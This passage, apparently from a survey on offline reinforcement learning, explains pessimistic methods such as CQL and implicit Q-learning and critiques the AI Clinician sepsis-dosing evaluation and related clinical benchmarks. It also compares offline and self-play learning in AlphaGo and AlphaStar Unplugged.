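Kumar and colleagues tested CQL mainly on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. Some logs came from a single policy and others from a mixture. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze by combining parts of runs that were not good routes to it. These are some of the scores:

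| Log | Imitation | Best earlier offline method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, one mediocre policy | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Two-legged walker, random and expert runs mixed | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| AntMaze, medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human and copied runs | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL had little advantage on logs from a single policy but did far better on logs from a mixture of policies, where a learner has to work out which behaviour to follow. In the mazes, it joined parts of different logged paths into new routes, though the robot usually failed in the large maze. On the pen task, plain imitation did better than any of the offline methods.

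These scores are now dated. Rawat cites results for the Decision Transformer, a 2021 model that predicts the next action given a requested total reward. It averaged 74.7 on nine D4RL tasks, compared with 54.2 for CQL and 47.7 for imitation.

For his 2026 survey, Rawat also ran a pricing simulation. A shop has 30 units of perishable stock, 20 periods to sell them and ten possible prices. The log contains 500 selling seasons under a sensible but somewhat random pricing rule. These are the average returns over 20 repetitions, as a share of the best possible:

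| Method | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Imitation conditioned on a target return | 97.0% |
| Plain imitation | 96.8% |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3% |
| CQL | 92.6% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 92.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 91.8% |
| Q-learning without pessimism | 24.7% |

Pessimism greatly improved Q-learning here, but the shop would have done better still by copying its old prices. Much of imitation's advantage came from the log, because the old pricing rule was close to optimal and imitation removed most of its randomness by choosing the most common price in each situation. One simulation can't rank the methods in general, and stitching had little chance to help in this one.

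Rawat tried four values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 5 and used the smallest, because larger ones made the policy copy the log in most situations. A shop with only its log would have to choose $\alpha$ by estimating how well each resulting policy would do, and choosing among those uncertain estimates is again subject to the optimizer's curse.

*Implicit Q-learning*, from 2022, is a gentler successor to CQL. It never asks for the value of an unlogged action, so it has nothing to push down. It estimates the value of a state from the logged actions alone, using a squared error that weights the good outcomes more heavily. Suppose two logged actions are equally common and have Q-values of 0 and 10. With a weight of 0.7 on errors below the outcome and 0.3 on errors above it, the estimate $v$ minimises

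$$0.7\,(10-v)^2+0.3\,v^2$$

which gives 7. An ordinary average would give 5, and a weight of 0.9 would give 9. The method leans towards the best logged action without taking a hard maximum. But if the action worth 10 makes up only 1% of the log, a weight of 0.7 gives just 0.23, so rare good actions still count for little.

*Batch-constrained Q-learning*, which is older than CQL, excludes any action that is much less common than the most common one in the same state. When Rawat made the logged prices 90% random, no price was rare enough to exclude, and the method's result fell to 25.6%. CQL and implicit Q-learning stayed near 92%.

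Zhang and colleagues change the next action used in the update, not the Q-values themselves. They train two networks, subtract half the gap between their estimates from the average, and move the next action slightly in the direction that raises this lower bound. With their setting, the lower bound equals the lower of the two estimates. They report that this improved two newer methods on D4RL. But as with the resampled models in the refugee simulation, both networks are trained on the same log and may produce the same wrong value.

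### A blurred border

In a table, each action is either in the log or not, but a neural network uses the same weights for all actions, so changing the value of one also changes the values of similar actions. Some of this generalisation is necessary, because a robot never repeats exactly the same movement and nearly every action would otherwise be unsupported. But the penalty generalises too, so lowering the value of an unsupported action can also lower the values of similar actions.

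An exaggerated example uses a straight line in place of a network. Suppose the log contains only doses of 0.4 and 0.5, equally often, with outcomes of 4 and 5. A line through the origin fits them perfectly and predicts 10 at a dose of 1, which nobody has tried. Now add CQL's two pushes, down on the dose that looks best and up on the logged ones. The slope becomes

$$10-\frac{0.55\,\alpha}{0.205}$$

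With $\alpha=1$, this is 7.3. The line now underestimates both logged doses, but its estimate is still highest at a dose of 1. Increasing $\alpha$ further eventually flattens the line, making the estimates equal for all doses. No value of $\alpha$ gives 0.5 a higher estimate than every other dose, because a straight line can't peak in the middle.

A network is more flexible, but how sharply its values fall at the edge of the data depends on its design and training. Kumar and colleagues measured this on the hopper by comparing the values of logged actions with the highest value among randomly chosen ones. With an earlier method, which restricts the policy but doesn't penalise the Q-values, some random action usually had a higher value than the logged one. The gap was largest when the log came from an expert, whose actions cover a narrow range. It kept growing during training, and the policy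 eventually got worse. With CQL, the logged actions generally had higher values than the random ones.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If a method stays close enough to the log, the rewards may hardly matter. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several hopper logs, agents trained on these wrong rewards moved forward well and stayed upright. These agents often did better than the policy that produced the log and a policy trained to imitate it, and occasionally better than agents trained on the true rewards.

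Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way the logs were made. Suppose every reward is at least −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The worst possible total is then −100, and a fully pessimistic learner assigns roughly this value to leaving the data. Staying within the data forever is worth 0 if all rewards are zero, and can't be worth less than −100 under any of the replacement rewards. The learner therefore favours policies that stay within the data for as long as possible. In the hopper logs, a run ended when the robot fell, so staying within the data meant not falling.

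Unlike pessimism, plain imitation does not account for the later consequences of an action. It copies the common action at each step, including steps that led to a fall soon afterwards. So pessimism can do better than imitation even when the rewards are uninformative.

The effect depends heavily on the log. A simulated cheetah can't end its run by falling, and all its runs have the same length. Agents trained on cheetah logs with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Logs that mixed many policies showed several ways to keep a run going, some much better than others, and training on them with wrong rewards usually gave worse results than training with true ones. CQL was less robust than the more strictly pessimistic algorithms. With wrong rewards, it mostly failed on the two-legged walker unless the log came from an expert.

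It also helped that, before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of each hopper and walker run that ended in a fall. Had those steps remained, falling would have been a logged event with a known value rather than something outside the data. With negated rewards, ending a run early could even have looked better than continuing.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the data. When the log comes from a single excellent policy, following that policy may be the only way to stay within the data, in which case pessimism amounts to imitation. In the stitching example, the log contains both moves from B, so the learner's choice depends on the reward and is not imitation. With zero rewards the learner has no reason to prefer C, and with negated rewards it goes to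 the dead end.

A high benchmark score for a pessimistic method may therefore reflect the log more than the method's ability to pursue a goal. Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as a routine control. If the score barely changes, the method didn't need the correct rewards to achieve it.

They also warn that changing the rewards won't easily remove a bias in the data. If a bank's log contains no loans to some group of applicants, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will keep refusing them, however high a reward the bank assigns to such loans.

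## Sepsis treatment: one policy chosen from 500

Hospital records, like a bank's, contain outcomes only for the choices people made. Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors in intensive care have to keep adjusting two treatments for it: fluid through a drip and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Practice varies widely, and nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient.

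In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London and several US institutions published the AI Clinician, a system that learned a dosing policy from past patients. They built 500 candidate policies and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) answered criticisms of the system.

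### How the AI Clinician learned

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. The developers used 17,083 admissions of patients with sepsis, 18.9% of whom died within 90 days. They took up to 72 hours of each patient's record and split it into four-hour steps, each with 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 patient states.

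The developers divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, "none" and four ranges, which gave 25 combinations. They counted how often each combination led from one state to another. The reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A standard algorithm then used the counts and rewards to find the combination with the highest Q-value in each state. Unlike pessimistic value iteration, it subtracted no margin for scarce data, although the developers did exclude rare treatments.

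The states depend on which patients are in the clustering data, so the developers repeated the whole procedure 500 times, each time with a different random 80% of the admissions. They used the other 20%, about 3,400 admissions, to estimate each policy's value by importance weighting, and resampled those patients to get a 95% lower bound.

They then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other US hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

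On this scale, a value of 84.5 means that at most about 8% of patients would die. In the test hospitals, 16.4% died. The doctors' value of 56.9 looks low for that death rate because the reward arrives only at the end of a patient's record and is therefore discounted. If the estimate for the new policy is right, better doses of two familiar drugs would prevent at least half of the deaths. The developers noted that attempts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed for 10 to 15 years.

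A result like this needs a lot of shrinkage. Suppose that before the study we expected a new dosing policy to change mortality by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the estimate has a standard error of 3 points. An estimated fall of 8 points then shrinks to about 2.5. That would still save many lives, but less than a third as many as the original estimate implies.

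### The highest of 500 lower bounds

The LCB rule, which chooses the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, is a reasonable way to pick a policy, but the winner's bound can't then be treated as an ordinary 95% bound. A 95% lower bound is above the true value 5% of the time. If 500 policies have independent errors, the chance that all 500 bounds are below their true values is 0.95^500, or less than one in a hundred billion.

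If the 500 policies are also equally good and their estimates have normal errors, the highest estimate is about 3.0 standard errors too high on average. A 95% bound subtracts only 1.6 standard errors, so the highest bound is still about 1.4 standard errors too high. To be 95% sure that none of the 500 bounds is too high, the developers would have had to subtract about 3.7 standard errors from every estimate. The Hoeffding margin in the LCB rule grows with the number of options for this reason.

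The 500 policies were trained on overlapping sets of patients, so their errors were probably similar, which reduces the problem. But even if every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the highest bound would be too high about 44% of the time instead of 5%.

The developers reported that once they had built enough models, the best lower bound for an AI policy consistently exceeded the upper bound for the doctors. The best lower bound cannot fall as models are added, so luck probably explains some of its rise. However, the developers compared it with the upper bound for whichever of the 500 models rated the doctors most highly, which was a harder test than using the average. When they held the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' behaviour policy with 500 different clusterings, the AI policy's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

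The second database solves part of this problem. Nobody used its 79,073 admissions to choose the policy, so luck in the Boston data can't inflate the estimate of 84.5. But errors that both databases share remain. If doctors in Boston and elsewhere give more vasopressor to patients who look worse in ways the 48 measurements miss, both sets of records will be misleading in the same direction. The test also used the same 750 states and weighting method, and it used deaths in hospital because the second database had no 90-day outcomes.

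### How many patients count?

A weighted estimate relies mostly on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. Its *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate about as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is patient $i$'s weight. If one patient has a weight of 50 and fifty others have a weight of 1, this is 100²/2,550, or about 4, even though the data include 51 patients.

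*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives a sepsis example with 3,855 patients for evaluating a treatment policy but an effective sample size of only a few dozen. Three of the paper's authors helped develop the AI Clinician.

Suppose doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time, independently at each step, and a typical record has 14 steps. The chance that they agree at every step is 0.7 to the power of 14, or about 0.7%, which leaves about 26 of the 3,855 patients. If 16% of such patients die, an estimate of the death rate from 26 of them has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

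The AI Clinician's test set was about 20 times as large, so at the same rate its effective sample size would have been several hundred patients. It may have been far smaller. Patients received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time, and close to the recommended amount of fluid only 36% of the time. Doses didn't have to match exactly, because each dose level covers a range, and agreement was probably more common in stable patients who needed neither treatment. Even so, few patients can have been treated as the policy recommended from start to finish.

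The developers avoided weights of exactly zero by letting the AI policy take its recommended action 99% of the time and spreading the other 1% over the alternatives. This softening keeps every patient in the calculation but doesn't add much information. If the doctors were equally likely to choose either of two actions, a patient who received the one not recommended would get about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient who received the recommended one.

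Resampling can also make a small effective sample look more reliable than it is. Suppose 26 patients carry nearly all the weight and all 26 survived. Every resample of those patients will also show no deaths, so the interval will be extremely narrow. But a policy with a true death rate of 11% would produce 26 survivors in a row about 5% of the time.

### Doing nothing outscored the doctors

The developers had also estimated the value of a policy that gave no patient fluid or vasopressors. In most of the 500 models, this policy scored higher than the doctors. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) said this result "does not pass the smell test" and took it as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation.

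Komorowski and colleagues replied that the weighted estimate for the zero-drug policy leaves out every patient who received a drug, so it includes only the healthiest. They are right, and the effect can be large. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs, and have a 5% death rate. The other 200 are severely ill and all receive drugs. Of these 200, 40% die, but 80% would have died without drugs.

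| | Death rate |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | 12% |
| No drugs for anyone, weighted estimate | 5% |
| No drugs for anyone, truth | 20% |

The AI Clinician's version of importance weighting divides by the total weight of the matching patients instead of the number of patients. When a whole group has no matching records, as with the severely ill here, the method effectively assumes they would have done as well as everyone else.

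But the explanation is also a reason to distrust the other estimates, because a method that can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors could do the same for the AI policy. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the AI policy is very different from doing nothing, and that if the bias towards healthy patients were strong, the AI policy would mostly recommend no drugs. This answer is not very convincing, because the developers computed each of the 500 policies from the counted transitions between states and used the weighted estimates only to choose among them. A bias in those estimates wouldn't have pushed any policy towards doing nothing, but it could still have inflated the chosen policy's score.

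Jeter and colleagues made a related objection. Some patients die despite good care, and those deaths count against the doctors but hardly count against an AI policy that would have done something different. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that little can be inferred where the AI policy and the doctors disagree, whichever was right, but saw no sign that this favored the AI policy. Gottesman and colleagues, though, illustrate how repeated disagreement can leave a sample with a different mix of patients from the original. An estimate from that sample doesn't show how the policy would do for the patients left out.

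The critics also tried to reproduce the system with 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, using one-hour steps. Their version had a high estimated value too, but it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. The reply is stronger on this point, because this was a different model trained on much sicker patients, 40% of whom died, and one example doesn't show how the original would behave. Leaving out untreated patients also removes one of the hardest decisions, when to start treatment. And the patient's doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, so they may have had a reason that the data didn't record.

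Critics also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, and a vasopressor can restore it, within a few minutes. The average for that step may then look normal, and the model could learn that patients with normal pressure do well on vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data. This objection matters more than most of the others because the system's main recommendation was to use vasopressors more often.

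Jeter and colleagues would have rewarded the system for keeping blood pressure in a healthy range as well as for survival. The developers had a good reason not to, because in past trials, treatments that improved measurements such as blood pressure or urine output had sometimes led to worse survival.

The remaining dispute was about the second database. The critics calculated that 83.5% of its patients had sepsis, an absurdly high share. Komorowski and colleagues showed that this calculation left out some 900,000 patients without sepsis, and put the figure at about 10.4%. The developers had excluded 331 of 459 intensive care units because their records were incomplete, and defended the exclusion as the cautious choice.

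The critics also pointed out that giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended seemed to make no difference to mortality in the second database, though it nearly doubled mortality in the Boston data. The reply says the Boston test set was small and noisy, and that doctors don't know whether restricting fluid is harmful.

It also mentions a weakness in some of the 2018 study's evidence. The study reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI's recommendations, but it averaged the differences over each patient's stay. Someone who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less therefore counted as a perfect match. Even with a better measure, the comparison wouldn't show that the doses caused the difference in mortality, because patients who need unusual amounts of a drug are often sicker.

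Since then, a randomised trial has tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. At 60 US centres, researchers assigned 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis to less fluid and earlier vasopressors, or to more fluid before vasopressors. They stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to find a benefit, and mortality was no lower with less fluid. This makes a halving of deaths harder to believe, though it doesn't refute the AI Clinician, which adjusts doses to each patient.

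### Only treatments that doctors already gave

As a precaution, Komorowski and colleagues let the system choose only among treatments that doctors had given fairly often in the same state, and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. They describe this as turning a "free-roaming entity" into an agent that suggests the best of doctors' usual decisions. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

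So in the other 237 states, the recommended treatment had a share of 5% or less. With about 14 steps per patient, the training data averaged roughly 260 records per state, so a 5% share is about 13 records. That is enough to show that doctors sometimes give the treatment, but it gives only a rough idea of how well the treatment works.

A minimum count is a cruder form of pessimism than a lower confidence bound. It excludes a treatment with four records but treats one with five the same as one with 200. If 19% of patients die on average, there is about a 35% chance that five patients all survive. The AI Clinician was less exposed to such chance results than the example suggests, because it valued a treatment by the states that followed, and each of those states pools many patients. But the filter doesn't remove the optimizer's curse among the treatments that pass it.

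With this precaution, the system can't discover a new drug, or a use of these two drugs that doctors have avoided. It also can't recommend an extreme dose, because each recommendation is the median of a dose range that doctors used. If nearly every doctor gives too much fluid to a certain kind of patient, and the better dose is too rare to pass the filter, the system will never recommend it.

A policy limited to treatments doctors already use can still improve on their results when they disagree with each other. Suppose that in some state 90% of patients receive a treatment with a 20% death rate, and 10% receive one with a 15% death rate. Giving everyone the second treatment would cut deaths from 19.5% to 15%. But with 260 records, only 26 patients received the better treatment, and the standard error of their death rate is 7 percentage points, which is too large to confirm a 5-point difference.

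The other source of improvement is stitching. The filter applies to each four-hour decision separately, so the system can combine common decisions into a course of treatment that no patient has ever received. If doctors independently chose the recommended treatment 30% of the time at each of 14 steps, only about one patient in 21 million would receive the full course. The policy is therefore less conservative than it looks. The combined course could be better than any doctor's practice, but almost no past patient's record could show whether it works.

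Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for "refining existing practices rather than discovering new treatment approaches". The effective sample size is larger when a policy stays close to what doctors did, which makes its improvements easier to check. The largest improvements may well come from policies that differ more.

### What if the rare treatments work?

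In 2024, other researchers followed the AI Clinician's approach to build ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive care unit, from the same Boston database. The simulation is complete, so anyone can calculate exactly how many simulated patients survive under a policy. But only 2,238 of its 17,825 combinations of state and treatment (713 states times 25 treatments) appear in the records more than 20 times, and the builders had to invent what happens after the other 87%.

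By default, a rare treatment works as well as the average of the common treatments in the same state. The software also has an option in which every rare treatment kills the patient. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, compared policies under both assumptions. They also calculated the highest survival rate that the records allow, which assumes that any rare treatment saves the patient. These are some of the survival rates:

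| Policy | Rare treatments kill | Rare treatments are average | Rare treatments always save | Patients who get at least one rare treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, common treatments only | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, unrestricted | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 | 13.3% |
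| Conservative Q-learning, unrestricted | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 | 3.6% |
| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 | 47.6% |
| Random choice | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 | 98.9% |

Choosing treatments at random keeps 78% of patients alive under the default assumption, but fewer than 1% if rare treatments are assumed to kill. Random choice looks about as good as the doctors under the default because most of the 25 treatments in any state are rare, and each rare treatment is assumed to work like a mixture of what doctors usually do in that state.

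One policy certainly beats another in this simulation if its lowest possible survival rate is above the other's highest. The best policy using only common treatments certainly beats unrestricted batch-constrained Q-learning, because its survival rate is at least 0.875 and Q-learning's is at most 0.838. But it doesn't certainly beat the doctors, whose rate could be as high as 0.892. Without an assumption about rare treatments, no policy certainly beats the doctors, or even random choice.

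Alif and colleagues compared pairs of policies in which at least one sometimes uses a rare treatment, and found a certain winner in only 6.6% of the comparisons. The share rises to 46.3% if rare treatments have no *hidden benefit*, meaning that they are no better than the average of the common ones they replace. But even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit lowers the share to 24.9%. For example, the restricted version of batch-constrained Q-learning beats the unrestricted one by about 0.002 when rare treatments are average, so a hidden benefit that saved two more patients in a thousand would erase its lead.

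The doctors' own range is wider than it needs to be because the simulation leaves out what happened after their rare treatments. The hospital has records of how many of its patients survived, so someone with those records could rule out the extremes of 0.416 and 0.892, but no such check exists for a new policy.

This benchmark also can't measure the benefits a method gives up by being pessimistic. Alif and colleagues prove that under either of its two assumptions about rare treatments, the best policy using only common treatments is as good as any other. If rare treatments are assumed to be average, a mixture of common ones can match them, and if they are assumed to kill, there is no reason to use them. A method that refuses every rare treatment therefore loses nothing on ICU-Sepsis, even if some of those treatments would save lives in a real hospital.

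Alif and colleagues checked their method on a separate sepsis simulator, where the correct answers were known. When they used the true probabilities for common treatments, none of 152,237 declared winners was wrong. When they estimated those probabilities from simulated hospital records, 10.6% were wrong. Most of the mistakes came from comparing two policies that used only common treatments.

One test used 2,000 simulated hospital stays and counted a treatment as common if it appeared at least five times. Five learning methods scored higher than a version of implicit Q-learning on the resulting benchmark but actually performed worse. All six used only common treatments, and one of the five was a form of pessimistic value iteration. This looks like the optimizer's curse occurring among common treatments, where a ban on rare ones gives no protection. Missing information did even more damage.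 When the benchmark left out whether patients had diabetes, 43.7% of the declared winners were wrong.

### Putting the advice in front of doctors

Later systems have mostly relied on records as well. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, added a penalty for unfamiliar treatments to implicit Q-learning and reported an improvement over doctors' decisions in the Boston data, but measured it with the method's own Q-values. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used conservative Q-learning to learn steroid doses from one set of hospital records and checked the results on another.

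A larger project, OVISS, used the records of 14,453 patients with septic shock at 232 US hospitals to learn when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor. The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* goes beyond the evidence. As Lesnick explains in a summary for doctors, patients whose care matched the model's advice were less likely to die, which is an association. *Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that earlier use of vasopressin does not reduce deaths in septic shock. That finding may not apply to OVISS's timing for individual patients, but it is a reason to want a trial before trusting the association.

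In practice, a doctor would see a system's recommendation and decide whether to follow it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), using 38 physicians, a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations and made some dangerous. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extremely high or low, so doctors might miss subtler mistakes more often. Doctors who reject unfamiliar advice could also block a real improvement, much as a penalty on rare actions does.

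Festor and colleagues studied invented advice, but *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) used a real system. The study first compared the system's recommendations with the original treatment of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors most want help, possibly because unusual combinations of illnesses leave fewer similar patients to learn from.

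The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, along with one of three types of advice from the system. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the recommendation would have been right only 31.8% of the time. A less prescriptive type of advice led to worse decisions, with 42.9% correct. Sivaraman and colleagues think a definite recommendation, even a poor one, probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

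This reflects well on the doctors, but it makes a policy's estimated value a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital. The estimate assumes that the policy is followed exactly, and these physicians often departed from it and did better as a result. The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% doesn't show that the advice helped, because the physicians might have done as well without it.

Only a prospective trial can measure the effect on patients, and the AI Clinician does not seem to have had one that tested survival. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* entry describes a first study in two hospital trusts, with an ethics opinion from January 2022. The system was to run in "shadow mode", with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* page describes the next planned study, which would use the system at the bedside in four intensive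 care units. It would enrol 64 participants and test whether the system could run in real time, in preparation for a large randomised trial. According to AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* entry, retrieved in June 2026, the study was due to finish in June 2023, but its registration was last updated in February 2023 and its status was unknown.

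## Go, chess and StarCraft: what records of human play can yield

A Go program can play out an unusual move thousands of times before choosing it, while a hospital can't treat past patients again to see what an unusual dose would have done. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished professional commentators, and it won that game. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, puts the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, based on AlphaGo's own model of human play.

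### A pessimist's view of move 37

The exact position at move 37 had almost certainly never occurred before, so a rule that counts records would have had no records of any move there. Suppose we pool 30,000 similar positions. If players choose a move like move 37 once in 10,000 positions, the pool has about three records of one. With about 325 legal moves, the Hoeffding margin for three records is 1.67, so even if all three players won, the move's lower confidence bound is −0.67. A common move with 9,000 records and a 50% win rate has a lower bound of 0.47, so the LCB rule picks the common move.

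Conservative Q-learning would hardly do better. Suppose move 37 turned a certain loss (scored 0) into a certain win (scored 1), and the learner were somehow given these values. With the earlier setting of $\alpha=0.1$, the tabular version would still play the move less than once in 500 such positions.

Refusing such moves is usually right. Strong players would almost never choose most of the 325 legal moves, generally because those moves are bad. A larger sample of human games would still only show how well move 37 works when humans play the rest of the game.

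### How AlphaGo collected new evidence

AlphaGo also started from human records. Its designers trained one network to predict experts' moves and improved it through games against itself. They trained a second network to predict who would win those games. During a match, a search used networks of both types to look ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, describe how such a search decides which move to examine next. It takes the one with the highest value of

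$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached after move $a$, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy network gives the move. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tries across all moves, and $c$ is a constant.

The second term is a bonus for moves with few tries, so this is an optimistic rule. Suppose $c$ is 5 and a popular move with a probability of 0.3 has received 90% of the tries. After 100 tries in total, the popular move's bonus is 0.16 and that of an untried move 37 is 0.005. After 10,000 tries, the bonuses are 0.017 and 0.05, so if the two moves otherwise look equal, the search examines move 37 next. Once it has examined move 37 a thousand times, that move's bonus is close to zero and the choice depends on the evaluations. In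 *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers that move 37 must have had a very high $Q$ to overcome its low probability.

The model of human play made AlphaGo examine move 37 later, but it didn't count against the move permanently. In conservative Q-learning, by contrast, the penalty for a rare action stays the same however good the action turns out to be.

AlphaGo's search could rely on its simulated moves because the rules of Go are known exactly. It could only estimate the value of the resulting positions, and picking the highest estimate risks the optimizer's curse. But the search tries an overrated move more often, which tends to bring the move's average value down. The value network had also learned from games that AlphaGo had played to the end, including games with moves that humans rarely play.

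A search that gives improbable moves few tries can still easily overlook a strong one by the opponent. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his 78th move, which Google DeepMind describes as just as unlikely as move 37.

### AlphaGo Zero

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. In each position, the search produced better move choices than the network alone, and the network was trained to match those choices and to predict the game's winner. The improved network then guided the next round of games.

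AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. That score overstates the effect of dropping the human games, because the new program also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered professionals' standard corner sequences and eventually came to prefer previously unknown variations.

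A program that learns from human records can surpass human players if it also plays its own games. AlphaGo Master, which used both human data and self-play, beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Without search, this version's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below that of the first AlphaGo.

### StarCraft II from replays alone

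In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents for the strategy game StarCraft II without self-play, using a fixed set of 1.4 million human games. The players were in the top 22% of the official ranking. A player has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, so almost every action is missing from the log in almost every situation.

The simplest agent imitated the recorded players. Another first imitated everybody, then trained further on games that the best players had won. Two "actor-critic" agents started from imitation and made an action more likely if it led to positions with a better chance of winning. A further agent used search to look ahead, but with a model of the game learned from the replays, whereas AlphaGo's search had the actual rules. These are their Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

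| Agent | Elo | Wins against a built-in opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model with search | 1578 | 95% |
| Actor-critic, with extra weighting for stability | 1563 | 97% |
| Actor-critic | 1548 | 98% |
| Imitation, then the best players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Imitation | 1380 | 88% |
| Older imitation agent (AlphaStar Supervised) | 1171 | 75% |
| AlphaStar Final, with online play | 2968 | 100% |

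The top three agents beat the older imitation agent in 90%, 93% and 90% of games. About half of their lead came from better imitation, since the new imitation agent was rated 209 points above the old one. Offline reinforcement learning added up to 198 more points, enough to beat the new imitation agent in about three games out of four. AlphaStar Final was far stronger than any of them, but it used several orders of magnitude more computing power and a separate network for each of the game's three races.

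The successful agents stayed close to the recorded play. They changed only the type of action and its timing, and left the choice of units and targets to the imitation policy. The search considered about 20 actions at a time, all drawn from that policy. The actor-critic agents judged positions by how often the recorded players had won from them. When Mathieu and colleagues instead estimated how often the new policy would win, the policy's actual win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from the data.

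Methods that departed further from the recorded play did worse. Using search during training made the policy collapse onto a few actions with overestimated values, and the policy was weaker after a second round of search-based improvement than after the first. Offline Q-learning never won a game against the built-in opponent. Batch-constrained Q-learning won about 83% of its games against that opponent, slightly less than imitation.

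Discarding the weaker players' games did not help either. An imitation agent trained only on the top players' games, about 2% of the data, won 65% of its games against the built-in opponent, while one trained on all the data won 84%.

The agents never played against people, so the ratings don't show whether they were better than the players they learned from. The benchmark also allowed researchers to tune their methods by playing real games, but a hospital with only its records can't tune a treatment policy by trying it on patients.

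Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, look for a way to move a policy further from the data without its performance collapsing. They replace one large change to the policy with several small ones, each starting from the policy produced by the last. On nine simulated robot tasks, they varied the total change allowed. With small changes, one step and four steps did about equally well, scoring 67 and 69. With medium changes, one step scored 42 and four steps scored 80. With the largest changes, the scores fell to 19 for one step and 41 for four.

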